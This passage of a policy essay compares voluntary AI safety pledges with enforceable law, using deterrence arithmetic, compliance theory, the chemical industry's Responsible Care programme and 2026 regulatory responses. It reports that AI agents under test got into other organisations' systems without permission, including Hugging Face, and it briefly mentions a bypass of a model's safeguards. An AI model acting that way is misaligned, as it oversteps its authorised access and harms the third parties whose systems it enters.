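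A similar treaty could cover the cross-border incident reporting that Balakrishnan suggested as a starting point. Governments could agree on which AI incidents to report, whom to tell and how quickly, without first settling who may train a frontier model. They would still need domestic laws requiring developers to report incidents to them.

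## Fast agreement against accountable enforcement

Critics of AI safety pledges often say that governments and companies agree quickly by giving up enforcement, and some of the main cases fit this claim. The Paris Call, which nobody can enforce, came 145 days after the leaders' talks at Évian, whereas the European Union took more than five years to give the Commission powers over frontier models.

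Other cases don't fit this pattern. California's legislators added the framework requirement to SB 53 only 82 days before the governor signed it. Even counting from the start of the stricter bill he vetoed in 2024, the law took less than two years. Governments began work on the Council of Europe's convention in 2019, but it is still not in force and gives nobody the power to fine a company.

The need for consent explains these differences better than speed does. Legislators have to bargain, but they need only a majority, and the laws they pass can bind companies that object. A summit text covers only those who sign it, and the organisers can collect signatures faster by asking for less. For a given group of potential signatories, a stricter duty or a stronger enforcer means slower agreement or fewer signatures.

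### Why quick agreements can be worth having

Political scientists who study international law often grade a commitment by how binding and precise it is, and by how far the parties let someone else interpret and enforce it. Negotiators can soften a text on any of these measures. The Council of Europe's convention is binding but vague. The companies that made commitments at Seoul accepted a precise deadline for publishing their frameworks, but they took on no legal duty and gave no outside body the power to judge whether they complied.

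Negotiators can agree on a softer text faster because they argue less over sentences that no court will apply. Governments also give up less control, and countries with different laws can sign the same document. For AI, perhaps the best argument for a softer text, which also favours the White House accord, is that a binding text written too early may require the wrong tests.

This case would be weak if people broke unenforced promises whenever it suited them. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assumed instead that states tend to comply with treaties. They argued that sanctions can't be the main reason, because they are costly, hard to organise and seldom used. They did not claim to have proved that states comply, since nobody can measure compliance in general. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no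 obvious way to score that record.

Their reasons for expecting compliance are mostly practical. Officials have no time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so they follow the rules unless something has clearly changed. Anyone in a ministry who wants to break a treaty has to persuade colleagues who treat compliance as standard procedure. States also help write the treaties they join, so the terms tend to suit them. When a state falls short, the cause may be an ambiguous text, a lack of money or skill, or events it could not control. In those cases it makes more sense to clarify the rule, offer help and publish each party's record than to punish.

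Some of this could apply to an AI company. If a developer's safety team tests every model before release, a manager who wants to skip the tests has to justify it to the team. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro also looks more like a disagreement about unclear wording than defiance. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is harder to explain this way, because the company understood the promise and decided that pausing alone would do more harm than good.

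Chayes and Chayes also accepted an "acceptable" overall level of compliance, judged by what the treaty is meant to protect. A trade agreement can survive a few illegal tariffs, but a rule against releasing models that could help someone start a pandemic may protect nobody if one company in ten breaks it. Even perfect compliance may achieve little if the rule is too lenient. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

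### How little the promises may have asked

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, found it plausible that states mostly keep their treaties, but doubted that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She finds that they make as few mistakes at concerts as orchestras in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose which treaties to sign, so a good compliance record may only show that they avoided difficult promises.

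Downs and his colleagues therefore look at the "depth" of an agreement, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, the other withdraws its cuts for a time. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 percent cut. But even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as cuts get larger. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, including how much each government values the future. More generally, an agreement may work without much enforcement until its members ask more of one another.

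The Seoul commitments partly bear this out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published a safety framework before they signed, so promising to publish one required little of them. The promise to stop required much more, and four of the six companies that had written down both halves of it have since weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. However, eight of the 20 signatories never published the promised framework, so companies do not reliably keep easy promises either.

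Retaliation works less well for AI safety pledges than in the tariff example. A country that breaks a trade agreement loses exports when its partner withdraws tariff cuts in response. If a developer drops its safety pledge because a rival has dropped one, the rival may lose nothing, and the public faces risks from two careless companies instead of one. Developers therefore have no good way to punish one another, so someone else has to penalize broken pledges.

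### When a breach pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about punishment in 1968. In its simplest form, a breach pays when

g > p × s

where g is what the company gains from the breach, p is the probability of a sanction and s is the size of the sanction. Downs and colleagues apply much the same test to treaties. The punishment has to cost the violator at least as much as it gained, which may be more or less than the harm it did to others.

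Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion has promised to test its new model for biological risks. The test would delay the release and cost the company €60 million in profit. Assume that skipping the test would break a summit pledge, California's statute and the EU's AI Act, and that a dollar is worth a euro.

| Commitment | Largest penalty | Expected penalty if the chance is 25% | Chance needed to outweigh the gain |
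|---|---|---|---|
| Summit pledge | None | None | No chance is high enough |
| California statute, one violation | €1 million | €250,000 | No chance is high enough |
| AI Act | €600 million | €150 million | More than 10% |

California's penalty alone would deter the developer only if the company expected the state to prove more than 60 violations. The European fine looks much more effective in the table, which assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum immediately. If the Commission instead imposed a third of the maximum after five years, and the company discounted future money at 10 percent a year, the fine would be worth about €124 million today. Its probability would then have to exceed 48 percent to deter the company.

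A company may also lose customers when people learn that it broke a promise. If q is the chance of exposure and r is the profit it would then lose, the breach pays when

g > p × s + q × r

With a 25 percent chance of exposure and a €200 million loss if exposed, the expected damage to the company's reputation is €50 million. Breaking the summit pledge would still be slightly profitable. A developer that sells mainly to hospitals and banks might lose more and so keep its promise.

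California's law also looks stronger when reputational loss is counted along with its penalty. If its rules on reporting and whistleblowers raised the chance of exposure from 25 to 40 percent, the expected reputational loss would rise to €80 million, which is more than the developer gains by skipping the test. But this would deter the developer only if customers care about what they learn.

The calculation assumes that every breach is deliberate, although a company can break a rule by accident. It leaves out other sanctions, such as court orders, damages and the Commission's power to recall a model. It also assumes that managers care about the company's long-term profits, but an executive who will collect a bonus for an early launch and leave next year may not worry about a fine five years from now.

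The most serious omission is the harm to everyone else. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a disaster that did €1 trillion of damage might cost its shareholders no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. A penalty imposed afterwards cannot adequately deter companies from taking that kind of risk. Regulators need a way to check the model, and if necessary stop it, before the damage occurs.

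### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has tested self-regulation without sanctions. Public opinion of the industry worsened in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, started Responsible Care, a programme it required all its members to adopt.

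Responsible Care resembled today's AI safety frameworks. The association listed over 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could in principle satisfy that rule by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

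*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether the programme had reduced pollution. The study used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. American law required these plants to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant given its size and branch of the industry, and measured whether each firm's plants did better or worse than expected. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

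They found no evidence that members improved faster. In some analyses members improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms. Dirtier firms were more likely to belong, perhaps because membership offered some protection from criticism. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half across the whole industry over the decade, so the association could have pointed to impressive progress by its members even though non-members were doing at least as well.

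King and Lenox acknowledge that their study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The researchers measured routine pollution, not worker safety or preparation for accidents, and their models explained little of the variation between firms. Non-members also improved faster after Responsible Care began, possibly because public pressure shifted to them, so the programme may have done some good outside its membership.

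King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, which another scholar had judged highly successful. The institute had fewer members, they faced less competition, and a federal regulator could act if they ignored the institute's advice. The institute twice passed its findings about a member to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Frontier AI also involves only a few companies, but they compete intensely, and no US federal regulator backs their pledges in this way.

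The chemical industry later made its Responsible Care programme stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative as saying that the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal government report credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care. He thinks effective programmes usually need pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, as well as an impartial check on members. Rechtschaffen (2000) similarly concludes that compliance with environmental law suffers without meaningful sanctions, although he also favours helping companies to comply.

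King and Lenox could do their study only because a law already required every large plant to publish comparable figures. AI researchers have no similar record of dangerous incidents at each developer, so they cannot tell whether companies that sign pledges are safer than those that do not.

### Who acted after the 2026 incidents

Several times in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' systems without permission, most prominently Hugging Face's in July. These incidents allow a fairly direct comparison between international commitments and national powers.

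| Body | What it did | What it can do to a company |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul commitments | Had no agreed procedure for responding | Criticise it |
| US Senate | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September | Demand documents and testimony, if a committee issues a subpoena |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirmed an investigation on 30 September and sent subpoenas in mid-October | Demand evidence and seek orders governing its conduct |
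| Eight state attorneys general | Sued OpenAI in mid-October | Ask a court for penalties and orders |
| Australian Parliament | Held a hearing | Question its representatives in public |

The European Commission also sent information requests, and California's Attorney General filed a lawsuit. None of these actions required negotiating a new agreement. The FTC could use its existing consumer-protection powers, although Congress had not written them with escaped AI agents in mind.

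The Hugging Face attack may not have prompted the FTC's investigation. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) repeats a New York Post report that the investigation had been under way for months. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency wanted documents on the incidents, the companies' safeguards and their privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that it sought marketing materials, which would help it compare what the companies did with what they had told customers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also has a part in promoting the industry his agency is investigating, because he sits on the White House's AI task force, which seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

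Governments mostly produced more international texts. Finland and Norway launched their call for control of frontier models in September, and the Paris Call followed in November. These may help later, but they did not give anyone the right to ask OpenAI what had happened. A government worried about an incident still had to rely on diplomacy or its own law.

By early December, none of the national bodies had announced a fine or a final order against OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents. A legislative hearing can force facts to be made public, but it cannot impose a penalty for an unsafe test. A lawsuit may take years, especially if the company appeals.

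Binding rules did not guarantee that officials heard about incidents either. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the law covers. A vague definition lowers p in the deterrence calculation, because the Commission cannot punish a breach it never hears about, and may struggle to prove that the company had to report one it does hear about.

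In late September OpenAI also postponed its newest model over safety concerns, and in November Anthropic said it had delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. Supporters of voluntary commitments can fairly cite these decisions, but the companies made them during investigations and public criticism, so it is hard to know what they would have done without that scrutiny.

### The June order and the problem of review

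The strongest national action of the year was a US export control order that came before the Hugging Face attack and was unrelated to any broken pledge. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government told the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using them (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, and they stayed off for 18 days.

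Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without a bypass. It also said it had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AISI and others.

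This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious interest in making the danger sound small. The government may have had secret information that justified the order, but neither customers nor Congress could judge that from a letter that gave no reasons. In an EU case, by contrast, the developer would normally see the Commission's findings and could challenge its decision in court.

American courts may offer less protection. If the order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export control statute, Anthropic could not have used the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agency decisions, because Congress exempted the act from it. The company could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution, but an 18-day shutdown may end before a court rules.

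If the developer in the earlier example earned a fifth of its turnover from two models and lost them for 18 days, it would lose about €197 million in sales. That is almost 200 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation, and the developer would lose it without anyone having to prove a violation.

An order like this is also a poor deterrent, because a penalty encourages companies to follow a rule only if following it lets them avoid the penalty. If a developer tests its model with the government for weeks, then loses the model three days after launch without being told why, it will fear the government without knowing what it should have done differently.

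The government could act quickly and still explain itself. Congress could let officials issue an emergency order on the day they discover a danger, but limit the order to, say, ten days. Officials would have to give the company written reasons within two days, and a judge with security clearance would decide whether to extend the order.

### Whether pledges lead to laws or replace them

Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (2010) lists three possible relationships between the two in its subtitle: "alternatives, complements, and antagonists". All three have some support in AI governance. California's legislators built on voluntary safety frameworks, so the pledge and the law complemented each other. British ministers have put a global agreement ahead of the domestic law their party once promised. White House officials have presented cooperation with companies as an alternative to regulation.

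The chemical industry's experience is ambiguous too. Basta, in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, mentions the view that companies started Responsible Care to head off a wave of regulation after Bhopal, but he thinks the programme's later audits were remarkable whatever the motive. We cannot observe the laws that legislators might have passed without the programme, and the same problem affects any claim that AI pledges have prevented legislation.

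Developers have increasingly asked for binding rules. In June 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a federal transparency standard. He argued that companies might become less willing to disclose safety information as their models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The argument is a good one, and Anthropic was already disclosing such information voluntarily.

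A year later, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough because Mythos had shown that models could pose serious cybersecurity risks. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he proposed that qualified outsiders test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under this proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as American aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

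OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that month, and Reuters reported in September that the company was pressing for mandatory national safety rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists duties that have to be carried out in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. For example, Congress could require comparable safety reports next month, but readers could not compare them until someone had settled what to measure and how. Meanwhile, companies might comply by publishing reports that told the public very little.

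In September Amodei again argued for voluntary action. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards together while laws are being made. He also admitted that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

One difficulty is probably antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by three months, customers might reasonably suspect a cartel. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises developers on this problem. The chemical association faced the same problem, since antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint code. A statute avoids most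 of the difficulty because the legislature imposes the delay and the companies do not have to agree on it.

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", with five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
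- Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block a model it considered unsafe.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies use compliance as a shield against lawsuits. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. These passages appear in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a long and partly sympathetic critique by Zvi, a blogger who follows AI policy.

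Zvi worries companies could satisfy most of the principles without becoming much safer. Anthropic already has one document for California's statute and another for its own safety policy, so a developer might write a minimal report for the regulator and keep its real reasoning elsewhere. He also thinks companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets. A statute could help by specifying what evaluators may see and letting them complain to an agency when a company refuses access.

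Other critics want Congress to go much further, including Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Legislators who share his fear could still adopt the waiting period, but they would have to decide how to apply it to foreign developers that train their models abroad.

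A company that asks for regulation may have selfish reasons. Anthropic already does much of what Amodei proposes, and would gain if its competitors had to pay for the same tests. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but legislators should write the details themselves and be particularly careful about copying existing pledges. A law that requires what the leading companies already do is easier to pass. California's legislators required companies to publish frameworks but left out the promise to stop.

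Legislators can also use a pledge to find out how serious a company is. They could put the pledge's wording into a bill, add an inspector and a penalty, and ask whether the company would support it. The company might have honest objections to the drafting. But if it has been keeping its promise, the bill should require it to change little. If it still opposed the bill, it would have to explain why it was willing to make the promise publicly but not to have it legally enforced.
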